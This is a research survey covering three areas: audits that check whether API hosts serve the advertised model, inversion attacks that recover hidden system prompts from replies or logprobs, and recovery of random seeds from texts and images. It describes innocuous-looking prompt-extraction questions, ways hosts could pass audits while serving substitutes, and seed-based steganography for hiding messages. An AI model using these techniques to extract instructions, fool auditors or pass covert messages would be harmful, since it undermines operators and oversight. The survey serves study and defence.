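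With 200 requests, this method wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% diversion with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When the replies were long and the older model came from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 0.07. This failure matters because an older release of the same model is a natural substitute for a host to use.

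In one side experiment, scoring long replies with only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, roughly what an API with a generous logprob limit returns, reduced the test's power from 0.69 to 0.08. The informative tokens are the improbable ones, and only someone with the weights can see their probabilities.

### Replaying the service's random choices

Both tests above discard information because they must allow for the many different replies an honest service could have written. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses the seed to narrow these to almost a single reply. It requires the most from the service, because the auditor needs the weights, the settings, the seed and the sampling procedure. With open-source software such as vLLM, the procedure is public and the caller can set the seed.

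Gumbel-Max sampling adds a random number *g*, generated from the seed, to each token's score *z*, and picks the token with the largest total:

chosen token = the *i* that maximises *z*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

The auditor feeds the prompt and the service's reply through the local copy in one pass, regenerates the same random numbers, and works out which token should have won at each position. If the service returned that token, the divergence is zero. Otherwise, the divergence is the gap between the winning token's total and the returned token's total.

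In an invented example at temperature 1, "mat" has a score of 2.0 and a random draw of 0.3, for a total of 2.3. "Sofa" has a score of 1.5 and a draw of 0.9, for a total of 2.4, so the service should return "sofa". If it returns "mat" instead, the divergence is the gap between the two totals, 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it returns "roof", which has a total of −1.2, the divergence is 3.6, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The auditor caps extreme values and averages the divergence over many tokens.

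Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models, with 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens per configuration. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest service and the auditor. They report detection as AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a misconfigured service scores higher than a batch from an honest one (0.5 is guessing). For the hardest of the three, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

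| What the service did wrong | Tokens in the batch | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 100 | 0.9999 |
| Ran 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.978 |
| Ran 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens in 8 bits | 1,000 | 0.979 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens in 8 bits | 3,000 | 0.998 |
| Used temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 |

A few ordinary replies are enough to expose 4-bit weights, while the 8-bit change takes a few thousand tokens to detect. The small temperature change was hard to detect, partly because the researchers counted several hardware setups as honest, which widened the range of results an honest host could produce. The average surprisal of the tokens, which can be measured without the seed, detected it better. But a host can get past that simpler measure by running a quantized model and adjusting the temperature until the average matches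 the expected value. When the researchers tried this, Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's compressed internal values instead of its tokens, and recognises 4-bit weights from the values for two tokens. The method needs the host's cooperation, because the host has to compute and send those values. It also can't show that the host sampled the text honestly, since a host could write any text and then run the right model over it to produce the values.

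Sampling at temperature 0 involves no random draw, so anyone can run the token check without a seed. In November 2025 the researchers did this for five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra both wrapped conversations in an older Llama format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap, so their weights may have been fine. Because the test measures the whole pipeline, a high score is a reason to investigate further.

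### Resold access and vendors' checks on their hosts

The same tests apply to resellers that offer cheap or unrestricted access to famous models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such "shadow APIs", which 187 research papers had used. They audited three in depth, covering eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all. Most of the models were closed ones from OpenAI and Google, so the researchers compared the reseller's output with the official API's, which requires no released weights.

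The main tool was fingerprinting, which involves sending an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match to its answers in a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one, and three more matched the advertised model, but suspiciously loosely. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

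Gemini-2.5-flash from all three resellers matched the right name but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's API. The paper conjectures that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the tools on honest and dishonest endpoints they set up themselves. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions, and the string-kernel test missed 18.67%. Their market audit covers only three resellers, chosen partly for popularity, between September and December 2025, and they don't extend the endpoint results to the other 14. Fingerprinting can only suggest a model that resembles the one behind an endpoint, and it can't establish the reseller's intent.

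Vendors have their own reasons to check, since a badly configured host makes their model look bad. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, published a tool that measures how closely third-party hosts' versions match a reference version when calling external tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

A vendor's own service can also malfunction. The same paper mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so Chinese or Thai characters appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so no customer could have checked those answers by rerunning the prompts on a local copy. If an open-weight vendor had the same bug, there would be a good chance of someone outside the company reporting it.

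### What a mismatch costs an attacker

An attacker can run these tests before attempting a reconstruction. How much a mismatch matters depends on the attack. Comparing two candidate prompts can tolerate some mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues often saw over 95% of tokens match the reference even under minor misconfigurations, so light quantization would probably leave prompt scoring usable. An attack that has to reproduce every random choice tolerates less, because a mismatch on one token in 20 is enough to break an exact replay.

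The attacker can estimate some of the service's unknown settings, which makes them less of an obstacle. When the service used a temperature of 0.5, the fitting step in *API-TAIL* estimated it at 0.498 on average. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which studies audits of services that route requests between models, reports that neighbouring temperatures are harder to tell apart from text alone. It also finds that how easily lower precision can be detected depends on the model and the questions asked.

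A hidden system prompt causes more trouble because it changes the output, as a different model would. In *API-TAIL*, an endpoint that openly inserts its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. A failed audit is a useful warning to a customer, but an attacker studying a chatbot can't tell from it whether the prompt or the model is responsible.

The natural workaround is to test the vendor's developer API without an added prompt, but this relies on the chatbot running the same model. It may not, as DeepSeek's July update changed only the API.

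### What a passed test leaves open

A pass means only that the auditor found no difference in the replies to its prompts that day. A test with a power of 77% misses nearly a quarter of real differences, and the host can change its model after the test. It can also serve the genuine model to auditors and a different one to customers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could pass the seedless version of Token-DiFR by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature 0. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary-looking prompts to make auditors harder to spot, but they haven't tried their test against a host that knows how it works and diverts the most revealing prompts to the genuine model. Synchronised seeds would close much of this gap if vendors agreed to expose them, but some may prefer to keep them secret.

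A substitute could also pass the check because its output is very close to the released model's. A customer who paid for the original has still been cheated, though perhaps not by much. The substitution may not matter to an attacker, because if they can't tell the service's model from their private copy after thousands of tokens, the copy is probably good enough for comparing prompts.

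## Recovering hidden prompts from outputs

An attacker can use a private copy of the model to score and rank guesses about a hidden prompt, but needs another way to generate those guesses. Prompt inversion methods generate them from a model's output text or probabilities. Researchers have published a series of these methods since 2023, and most don't need the target model's weights, so an attacker with only the API could use them too. The benefit of paired access depends on how much better these methods work when the attacker also has the released model.

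### Wording, meaning and confirmation

An attacker may want a prompt's exact wording, its meaning, or confirmation of a guess. Someone looking for a password that an operator put in a system prompt needs the exact characters. Someone copying a chatbot only needs a prompt that makes a model behave the same way. A developer who suspects a rival of copying its prompt already has the text and wants to know whether the rival's service uses it.

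Researchers use exact match and BLEU to measure how closely recovered prompts match the wording of the originals. Exact match is the fraction of prompts recovered word for word. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the number of short word sequences that two texts share. To compare meaning, researchers use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about) or ask GPT-4o whether the two prompts would produce similar outputs.

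Embedding similarity is a lenient measure of whether a recovered prompt has the same meaning as the true one. In *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5's guesses had a BLEU score of only 4, but their embeddings were 78% similar to those of the true prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) dropped the measure because every method scores so high on it.

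A recovered prompt can also sound right but omit something important. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the hidden prompt describes a chatbot called "Senior Companion". The recovered version has the name, the elderly audience and the friendly tone, but leaves out the reminders about appointments and medication. That might be enough to build a similar chatbot, but not to learn everything the original does.

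### Reading a prompt from probabilities

Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and looked at how the probabilities a model assigned to the next token changed further on. The likely tokens soon had almost the same probabilities as before, but small differences persisted among the unlikely ones. A model's prediction of the next word therefore contains information about words much earlier in the text.

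The researchers trained a second model, called an inverter, to read those traces. They ran Meta's Llama 2 7B on about 2.3 million prompts and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as the next token after each prompt. They then trained T5, a small text-to-text model with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct the prompts from these probabilities. On prompts held out from training, it recovered 27% word for word, or 23% when the target was the chat version of Llama 2. It had difficulty with names. For example, it reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as the same kind of question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

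An API rarely returns the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens, but some let the caller add a number, the logit bias, to any token's score. Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.5 and "roof" 0.05. At temperature 0 the service returns "mat" until the caller raises the score of "roof" by about 2.30, which is the natural logarithm of 0.5 / 0.05. By searching for the bias at which the output changes, the caller learns the difference between the two tokens' original scores. Doing this for a whole vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt.

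Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS, needs far fewer because the probabilities are highly redundant. A language model computes each token's score *z*ᵢ from a hidden state *h*, a list of *D* numbers, using a fixed row of weights *w*ᵢ for that token:

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ₖ = *z*ᵢ − *z*ₖ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ₖ) · *h*

The subtraction removes the part of the formula that depends on the whole vocabulary. About *D* such differences therefore contain all the information in *h*, and so in the full set of probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of logprobs required from 100,277 to an estimated 4,600. PILS passes the differences to a trained inverter and doesn't need to know the rows *w*ᵢ. Someone with the released weights would know the rows and could solve for *h* itself.

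The saving lets PILS use probabilities from many positions in the reply, which helps because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, the inverter could identify the prompt word "afraid" only after the reply had reached "fear". With 64 positions, PILS recovered 51% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method that used probabilities. With 32 positions, it recovered 33% of Llama 3 Instruct prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the newer model's more thorough late training makes it harder to invert.

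System prompts were much harder to recover. On prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, PILS had a BLEU score of 10.8, which rose to 16.4 after extra training on 50 examples.

An attacker also needs a service that has a hidden prompt and returns logprobs, and many services lack one or the other. On a vendor's developer API, the customer normally writes the system prompt, so there may be nothing to recover. A chatbot website has a hidden prompt but usually returns only text. These methods are most dangerous where a company adds its own instructions to an API that returns logprobs.

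### Reading a prompt from ordinary text

Output2prompt recovers a hidden prompt using only a model's replies to ordinary questions. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained T5 to reconstruct the prompt from 64 of these replies. The method recovered 21% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, close to the earlier result from probabilities, after training on 30,000 prompts instead of two million.

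To recover a system prompt, the attacker asks the chatbot for 16 short sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. None of these requests looks like an attack, whereas a filter can catch a direct request such as "repeat everything above this line."

The researchers trained this version of output2prompt on synthetic system prompts. They collected the names and descriptions of about 26,000 real GPT Store chatbots and had GPT-3.5 write a prompt of about 200 tokens for each, beginning with "GPT Description:". Output2prompt had a BLEU score of 36.8 on new prompts of this kind, but only 6.4 on 29 real GPT Store prompts. GPT-4o still judged that 22 of the 29 recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs to the originals.

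That drop suggests that much of the higher score came from a shared template and author. Prompt length also matters. When the hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens, the recovered ones averaged 204, so they were closer to summaries than copies.

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026) trains an inverter to write text backwards. The method starts the target model from each token in its vocabulary, lets it continue, and reverses the resulting sequences. The inverter, a new model, learns to predict the next token of the reversed text, which is the previous token of the original. Given a reversed reply, it continues past the beginning of the reply and into the prompt.

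This inverter needs only one reply, and sampling from the inverter several times gives several possible prompts. After fine-tuning it on 400 examples, the researchers tested it on user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, but not on system prompts. They report an "exact match" score of 64.8 for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. This can't be the usual percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because each perfect recovery scores 100 on token overlap, and the average overlap score was only 63.6. Output2prompt scored 25.4 on the same "exact match" measure, so PTP does look better at recovering the wording, though output2prompt was slightly ahead on embedding similarity.

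None of these text methods needs the target's weights, but they do need many of its outputs for training. Anyone with a private copy of the model can generate these without paying for queries or the vendor seeing what they are doing. But the cost of using an API isn't prohibitive. Zhang and colleagues trained the system-prompt version of output2prompt on text from GPT-3.5, a closed model, using four questions for each of 25,000 prompts.

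### Using the target model as a decoder

Inv²A, the method behind Ye and colleagues' argument that paired access is realistic, uses the model's weights. Its premise is that a model trained to turn prompts into replies has also learned something about turning replies into prompts. As evidence, Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on answering instructions and found that it also gave a higher probability to the instruction, given the answer. Training it to recover instructions from answers improved the probabilities for ordinary answering but lowered the BLEU of the answers.

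Simply asking the model to reverse a reply works badly. When Ye and colleagues gave Llama 2 a reply with four worked examples and asked for the prompt, the BLEU was 1.3. They therefore put a trained component in front of the model:

1. An encoder taken from T5 reads the reply and produces a series of vectors.
2. A projection layer converts the vectors to the form that Llama 2 uses internally for its input tokens.
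3. Llama 2, with its weights frozen, receives these vectors along with the reply itself and writes out a prompt.

Both inputs in step 3 matter. With the encoder's vectors alone, BLEU falls from 35.2 to 16.5.

If the attacker has several replies to the same system prompt, the encoder reads each separately and the method joins the results. Comparing every token with every other takes work proportional to the square of the text's length, so reading eight replies separately takes about an eighth of the work of reading them as one long text. Output2prompt also reads replies separately.

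Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to replies to the same prompt and dissimilar vectors to replies to different prompts. This teaches it to ignore differences that come only from random sampling. In the second, the encoder and projection layer learn from replies paired with their known prompts, using error gradients passed back through the frozen Llama 2. This stage requires the weights of whichever model does the decoding, because an API doesn't return gradients. Training took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

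The main experiments targeted LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For user prompts, Ye and colleagues drew 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each of eight public instruction collections. For system prompts, they drew the same numbers from output2prompt's synthetic GPT Store set. The attacker saw one reply for a user prompt and eight for a system prompt, each up to 256 tokens long.

| | User prompts, output2prompt | User prompts, Inv²A | System prompts, output2prompt | System prompts, Inv²A |
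|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 35.34 | 41.78 | 21.25 | 24.34 |
| Exact match | 3.99% | 10.43% | 0% | 0.40% |
| GPT-4o judges outputs similar | 59.5% | 74.5% | 79.2% | 94.2% |

An exact match rate of 0.40% means two system prompts out of 500. The attack almost never recovers the exact text of a system prompt, but it is apparently very good at recovering the meaning, at least for synthetic prompts. Ye and colleagues didn't test Inv²A on real GPT Store prompts, where output2prompt's score fell sharply.

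They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on each collection before attacking it, so that its replies would follow the prompts more closely. This may have made the prompts easier to recover. Their attacks on other models that they had not fine-tuned recovered user prompts with BLEU scores between 27 and 40.

None of these experiments attacked a live service or included search results, hidden reasoning or earlier turns of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a live test by sending real GPT Store prompts to OpenAI's API, but they simulated the chatbots instead of attacking the published ones.

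### What the exact weights add

Ye and colleagues' experiments allow a fairly direct estimate of how much the attacker gains from decoding with the target model. They kept the same target but decoded with Qwen2, a model from a different company, instead of Llama 2. BLEU fell from 35.20 to 33.38 and exact match from 6.65% to 6.55%. Output2prompt scored about 29 BLEU in what seem to be comparable tests, so Inv²A kept roughly two-thirds of its lead after the swap. Most of the improvement seems to come from decoding with a large pretrained model instead of T5, even if that model isn't the target.

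Quantizing the served model reduces the advantage further. When the researchers attacked a 4-bit version of Llama 2 using an encoder trained on the original, Inv²A scored 36.09 BLEU and output2prompt scored 35.08.

The prompts can also differ from the training data. On a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger Llama 2 model as the target, Inv²A scored 30.4 BLEU. GPT-4o scored 29.6 when given four examples and asked to guess the prompts. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, but anyone can pay to use the model.

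The exact weights add only a little when the attacker sees just text, but they matter more when the attacker sees probabilities. The inverter that Morris and colleagues trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat had a token overlap score of 76 on that model, but only 44 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 43 on the 70-billion one. PILS scored 84 on the model it was trained on and 38 on a Mistral model, where output2prompt scored 61. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learns details specific to the model it was trained on, while a method that uses only text has to rely on more general patterns. An attacker trying to invert probabilities therefore has good reason to train on the target model, and a released copy is the cheapest way to do it.

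### Searching with gradients

SODA, introduced in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), searches directly for an input that makes the attacker's private copy of the model reproduce the observed output. Because it has no trained inverter, it relies on the weights much more heavily than methods that use one.

There are too many possible prompts to try each one, so SODA starts from a blend that gives every token in the vocabulary an equal share at each position of the unknown prompt. It runs the blend through the model, compares the resulting probabilities with the observed ones, and uses the gradient to raise some shares and lower others. After each step, it takes the token with the largest share at each position and stops if that text reproduces the observed probabilities. If the search gets stuck, SODA periodically clears its memory of recent steps and, less often,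 starts again from a random blend.

SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs between 1 and 10 tokens long from the full probabilities for one output token, compared with 19.7% for the next-best method. Natural text was easier to recover, and SODA recovered sentences of up to 17 tokens with several restarts.

However, those tests used a 33-million-parameter model built to write children's stories. Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on models of up to 3 billion parameters. On the largest, it recovered 42% of five-token inputs, 0.4% of eight-token inputs and none of the nine- or ten-token inputs, and a full search took about 25 minutes per input. A system prompt can easily be 200 tokens long, and the models behind public services are often hundreds of times larger, so SODA in its present form is no threat to them.

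Its results still show what white-box access can do with a small amount of information. Morris and colleagues' inverter performed poorly until it had almost the whole set of probabilities. SODA did nearly as well with the top 100 of 50,257 as with all of them, although on much shorter inputs. The table gives its success on inputs of up to three tokens when it observed 25 output tokens:

| Logprobs returned at each position | Inputs recovered exactly |
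|---|---|
| None, text only | 14.8% |
| Top 1 | 43.8% |
| Top 5 | 85.7% |
| Top 25 | 93.4% |

In 2024, DeepSeek's API offered up to 20 logprobs, which is near the bottom of this table. On short inputs at least, 20 logprobs give an attacker who can compute gradients most of what they need, though a vendor might reasonably consider this a small disclosure because it covers less than 0.1% of a modern vocabulary.

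Without logprobs, SODA recovered only 3.6% of inputs of 1 to 10 tokens, even though the test assumed that the service always picks the most likely token. SODA is the only method here that clearly requires paired access, meaning both the weights and the service's outputs, but it works well only when those outputs include logprobs.

### When different prompts give the same reply

Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2". Someone who sees only the "2" can't tell which prompt produced it, however good their method.

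Extra replies help an attacker only if the candidate prompts would produce different replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a historian, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user types "CHANGE". Unless someone types that word, the replies will probably reveal almost nothing about the second role, and an attacker who recovers the historian prompt has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The same is true of an instruction about refunds if nobody asks about refunds. An attacker who can choose the questions has an advantage over one who collects old replies, but still has to think of questions that bring out the hidden instructions.

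Probabilities remove much of this ambiguity. Skapars and colleagues cite a theoretical result that distinct inputs to a language model produce distinct internal states, and these differences usually affect the output probabilities even when the most likely token is the same. For example, the model might give "2" a probability of 0.97 after "3-1" and 0.98 after "1+1" (invented numbers), with thousands of smaller differences among the other tokens. In their text-only tests, the search sometimes found a different input that produced the same output, but they found no false matches when it used full probabilities.

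### Confirming a guess

Checking whether a candidate prompt is the hidden one avoids the hardest part of inversion, which is searching through possible texts. Prompt Detective runs this check through an API by comparing the average meaning of two groups of replies. An attacker with the weights can also calculate how likely saved replies are under the candidate prompt.

If the service returns logprobs, SODA's final check suggests a quicker method, which is to run the candidate prompt through the private copy and check whether the probabilities match. Skapars and colleagues found no false positives, so a match is strong evidence. But they ran both the target and the search locally, where the probabilities for a correct prompt could match almost exactly. A live service on different hardware would add rounding differences, and an investigator would have to decide how large a difference to accept.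 Hidden text elsewhere in the input, such as the date, would also keep a correct guess from matching.

Failing to find a matching input is weaker evidence than finding one. Skapars and colleagues consider a company accused of producing a harmful text. SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so they argue that an unsuccessful search gives 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the text. But the confidence also depends on how likely the investigator thought such an input was before the search. An unsuccessful search lowers a 50% chance to about 9%, but a 90% chance only to about 47%.

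Suhail and colleagues check recovered prompts by giving them to the target and comparing the new replies with the old. This is a sensible test for someone who wants a working substitute, but it can't show that a recovered prompt is the original, since a different prompt may produce similar replies.

Inv²A has an optional step that uses the target model's weights to choose among candidate prompts. It rewords the observed reply a few times, recovers a prompt from each version, and keeps the prompt under which the target gives the original reply the highest probability. One round raised BLEU from 35.20 to 35.97. Only about 15% of samples triggered the step, which suggests a gain of around 5 points on those samples. The step can only choose among the few prompts the inverter proposes.

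### What the secret is worth

Ye and colleagues treat system prompts as a developer's assets, which may contain a company's rules for when to use a tool, its safety policies, or the tone that distinguishes its product. They warn that a leak could help competitors and people trying to get around the rules. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that prompts should not count as secrets. They advise developers never to put confidential information in a prompt that produces public outputs, and not to rely on a hidden prompt to stop others cloning an application. Morris and colleagues add that hiding prompts makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise and regulate the systems that use them.

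The results mostly support Zhang and colleagues' advice. A competitor needs the prompt's meaning, which inversion recovers best, and can get it without the weights or suspicious questions. Hiding the prompt may slow a competitor down, but building a business on its secrecy seems unwise. An operator who assumes from the start that the prompt is public also loses less if the vendor later releases the weights.

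Inversion is much worse at recovering passwords and names, which have to be exact and which a fluent guess tends to replace with something more common. Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal information. With access to the weights, it recovered 139 private tokens, under 1% of those present, including 9 from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers. It recovered no message in full. (This is a poor reason to put a password in a system prompt, because a direct request might still get the model to repeat it.)

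Treating prompts as public works less well for users than for operators. An operator can write a system prompt assuming everyone will read it, but someone asking about a medical test result has to include private information. The risk of exposure is greatest for people who publish a reply and assume the question remains private, and for users of distributed inference, where a stranger's computer produces the last part of the output.

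### Defences that researchers have tested

Raising the temperature makes replies more varied and less closely tied to the prompt. Within the usual range, this had little effect on Inv²A, whose BLEU score was 35.4 at a temperature of 0.5, 34.8 at 1.0 and 30.1 at 2.0. Ye and colleagues report that the attack performs much worse above 2.0, but replies at those temperatures differ drastically from the model's normal output, and few customers would want them.

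Changing the temperature looked more effective in Morris and colleagues' tests on probabilities, where their inverter worked best at 1.0 and got worse above and below it. But they didn't test an attacker who adapts to the change. Temperature scaling divides every difference between two logprobs by the temperature, so an attacker who knows or can estimate the temperature could multiply the differences by it to recover the original values, apart from rounding. Cutoffs such as top-k and top-p are harder to undo because they discard the unlikely tokens.

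Later work showed that returning only text and setting the temperature to 0 isn't foolproof, although Morris and colleagues had concluded that it was the only protection that was. Text-only methods recover a good deal of a prompt's meaning. A service at temperature 0 gives nearly the same reply each time to the same question, but an attacker studying a system prompt can ask different questions. Withholding logprobs still makes exact recovery much harder, and SODA's rate fell from 79.5% to 3.6% without them. Removing the logit bias setting blocks PILS where the attacker has to reconstruct the logprobs, as Nazir and colleagues acknowledge, but some developers use that setting.

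Ye and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the model's first layer, after measurements suggested that the early layers carry most of the information their decoder uses. This hindered inversion more than raising the temperature did. But at the setting they considered a relative balance between protection and quality, it also reduced the BLEU of the model's ordinary replies by about 8%. They describe defence without loss of quality as an open problem.

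Noise has further drawbacks for a vendor that has released the weights. It changes only the hosted copy, so an attacker can still decode with the clean one, and the experiment with Qwen2 suggests that a modest mismatch between the two copies does little to hinder decoding. Customers who compare the service with the release would probably notice the noise and might conclude that the vendor had secretly switched to a cheaper model.

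## Recovering the random seed behind a text or an image

A random seed can be easier to recover than a hidden prompt, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. The seed is a single number, some widely used programs allow only 2³² of them (about 4.3 billion), and a modern graphics processor can try them all. Someone with the model's weights can therefore sometimes work out which seed produced a text, and researchers have recovered the seeds of images in a similar way.

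### Narrowing down the seeds

llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, uses one random number per token to pick from the range between 0 and 1, so the chosen token shows roughly what that number was. If the text has "sofa", which ran from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example, about 70% of all seeds would have given a number outside that interval, and the attacker can discard them. "Roof" would eliminate 95%. The attacker repeats this at the next token with the seeds that remain. The true seed lands in the right interval every time, while a wrong one soon misses.

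The width of a token's interval is the token's probability, so a wrong seed passes each test with that probability. The share of wrong seeds that pass every test is the product of the token probabilities, which is the reply's likelihood:

expected wrong survivors ≈ 2³² × Πₜ *p*(*y*ₜ) = 2^(32 − *S*)

*S* is the total surprisal of the text in bits, the sum of −log₂ *p*(*y*ₜ) over all tokens. A token with a probability of 50% contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of about 57% contributes 0.8 bits.

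If the tokens average 0.8 bits each, 40 tokens contribute 32 bits, and the attacker should expect one wrong seed to remain alongside the true one. After 60 tokens, the expected number of wrong seeds remaining is 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1/65,000, so the seed that is left is almost certainly the right one.

A 64-bit seed would only double the text the attacker needs, from 40 tokens to 80. But the attacker would have 4.3 billion times as many seeds to try, so a longer seed protects against this attack by increasing the computation the search requires.

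### Why real texts need more tokens

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the tokens, but a published text contains only characters. A model may have written "Hello" as one token or as "Hell" followed by "o", and the two versions use different numbers of random draws, so a single wrong split can misalign every later token with its draw. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, ran a standard tokenizer on texts averaging roughly 570 to 760 tokens. The result needed between one and four corrections per text, on average, to match the original tokens.

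Some tokens also give an attacker almost no information about the seed. After "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", "Obama" covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so nearly every seed would produce it. If the top-p cutoff is below 1 and one token's probability exceeds it, llama.cpp returns that token without drawing a random number. The hundredth token might then correspond to the ninety-fifth random number. An attacker who knows the prompt can recompute the probabilities and see where this happened, but one who doesn't can no longer tell which random number goes with which token.

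### When the attacker knows the prompt

Mächtle and colleagues proposed seed recovery as a way to send hidden messages. The sender uses a 32-bit message as the seed to generate an ordinary-looking text, then publishes the text. The recipient recovers the seed, which is the message. An eavesdropper would do the same work as the recipient to recover it.

The researchers tested six models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Five had about 3 to 4 billion parameters and the sixth was a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. All ran in llama.cpp with weights quantized to about 4 bits. Each model wrote 125 texts of up to 500 tokens, using its default settings and a random 32-bit seed.

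To recover a seed, the program feeds the known prompt and the text back through the model. It starts with a list of all 2³² seeds and deletes each one that would have produced a different token from the one in the text. Where the text could be split into tokens in more than one way, the program follows each split with its own copy of the list. It drops a split when its list is empty, which usually happens within a few tokens.

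The search found the right seed for 84.5% of the texts. Successful searches took an average of 34 seconds on one data-centre GPU. The success rate ranged from 76.8% for Gemma 3 to 93.6% for Llama 3.2, but it varied more by kind of text than by model. The table also gives the share of near-certain tokens, which the researchers measured on a similar set of texts.

| Kind of text | Near-certain tokens | Seeds recovered |
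|---|---|---|
| News in English | 5.2% | 97.3% |
| News in German | 6.7% | 96.0% |
| Stories | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Answers to medical questions | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| Python code | 24.4% | 56.7% |

Code is hard because brackets, keywords and indentation are very predictable. Near-certain tokens don't explain the whole ranking, since stories had the fewest of them and still came third. Of the 116 failed searches, 44 hit the 100-second time limit because there were too many branches to follow, and the other 72 finished without finding a unique seed.

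### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

With the wrong prompt, the attacker computes slightly wrong intervals, so even the true seed misses some of them. Mächtle and colleagues therefore count how many intervals each seed hits and choose the seed with the most. To allow for small errors in splitting the text, they also shift the sequence of random numbers by one place in each direction and keep the highest count.

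The substitute prompt can be empty. On average, intervals computed with an empty prompt covered 67% of the true ones, and a prompt that GPT-4o made up did no better. A good guess at the topic therefore doesn't seem to help much, presumably because the text soon makes the topic clear.

The method needs longer texts because, in a short one, a wrong seed can score higher than the true seed by chance. For a rough calculation, suppose that a wrong seed hits 45% of the intervals on average (an invented figure) and the true seed hits 67%. Over 100 tokens, a typical wrong seed would get 45 hits, but the highest-scoring of 4.3 billion would get about 76, more than the true seed's 67. Over 600 tokens, the highest-scoring wrong seed would get about 346 hits and the true seed about 402.

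In the experiments, recovery almost always failed at 100 tokens. By 600 to 800 tokens it was perfect for most combinations of model and kind of text, and it eventually reached 100% for 24 of the 30 combinations. Most of the exceptions involved code, and for two of the models the search never recovered a seed from code. Trying all 2³² seeds took about 12 seconds, after computing the intervals, which took as long as generating the text.

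These results come from favourable settings. The researchers used a temperature of 1.1, which had worked best in an earlier test, and turned off the top-p cutoff by setting it to 1, so that every token used exactly one random number. They generated only ten texts of each kind at that setting and excluded any that were too short for the length they were testing. A score of ten out of ten is encouraging, but it could also come from a method that works 80% of the time.

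In the earlier test, which searched a million candidate seeds, recovery at a temperature of 1.1 succeeded for at most 74% of texts. Short replies presumably account for most of the difference. Success fell to between 42% and 46% at a temperature of 0.7, to under 20% at 0.5, and to zero at 0.1. At 0.1, "mat" from the earlier example would cover about 99.4% of the range, so seeing it in the text would rule out almost no seeds.

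### Recovering the seed of an image

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random numbers, called noise, and gradually remove the noise to leave a picture that fits the prompt. The seed determines the starting noise. The finished picture keeps a trace of this noise. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) used that trace to recover the seed.

The tool SeedSnitch converts the image back to the compressed form the generator works in. It then produces the starting noise for each candidate seed, measures the average squared difference between that noise and the compressed image, and chooses the seed with the smallest difference. It doesn't need the prompt or generate any images. In a test on 1,000 images with seeds between 0 and 100,000, it found every seed, taking about 85 seconds per image.

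#### The 32-bit limit

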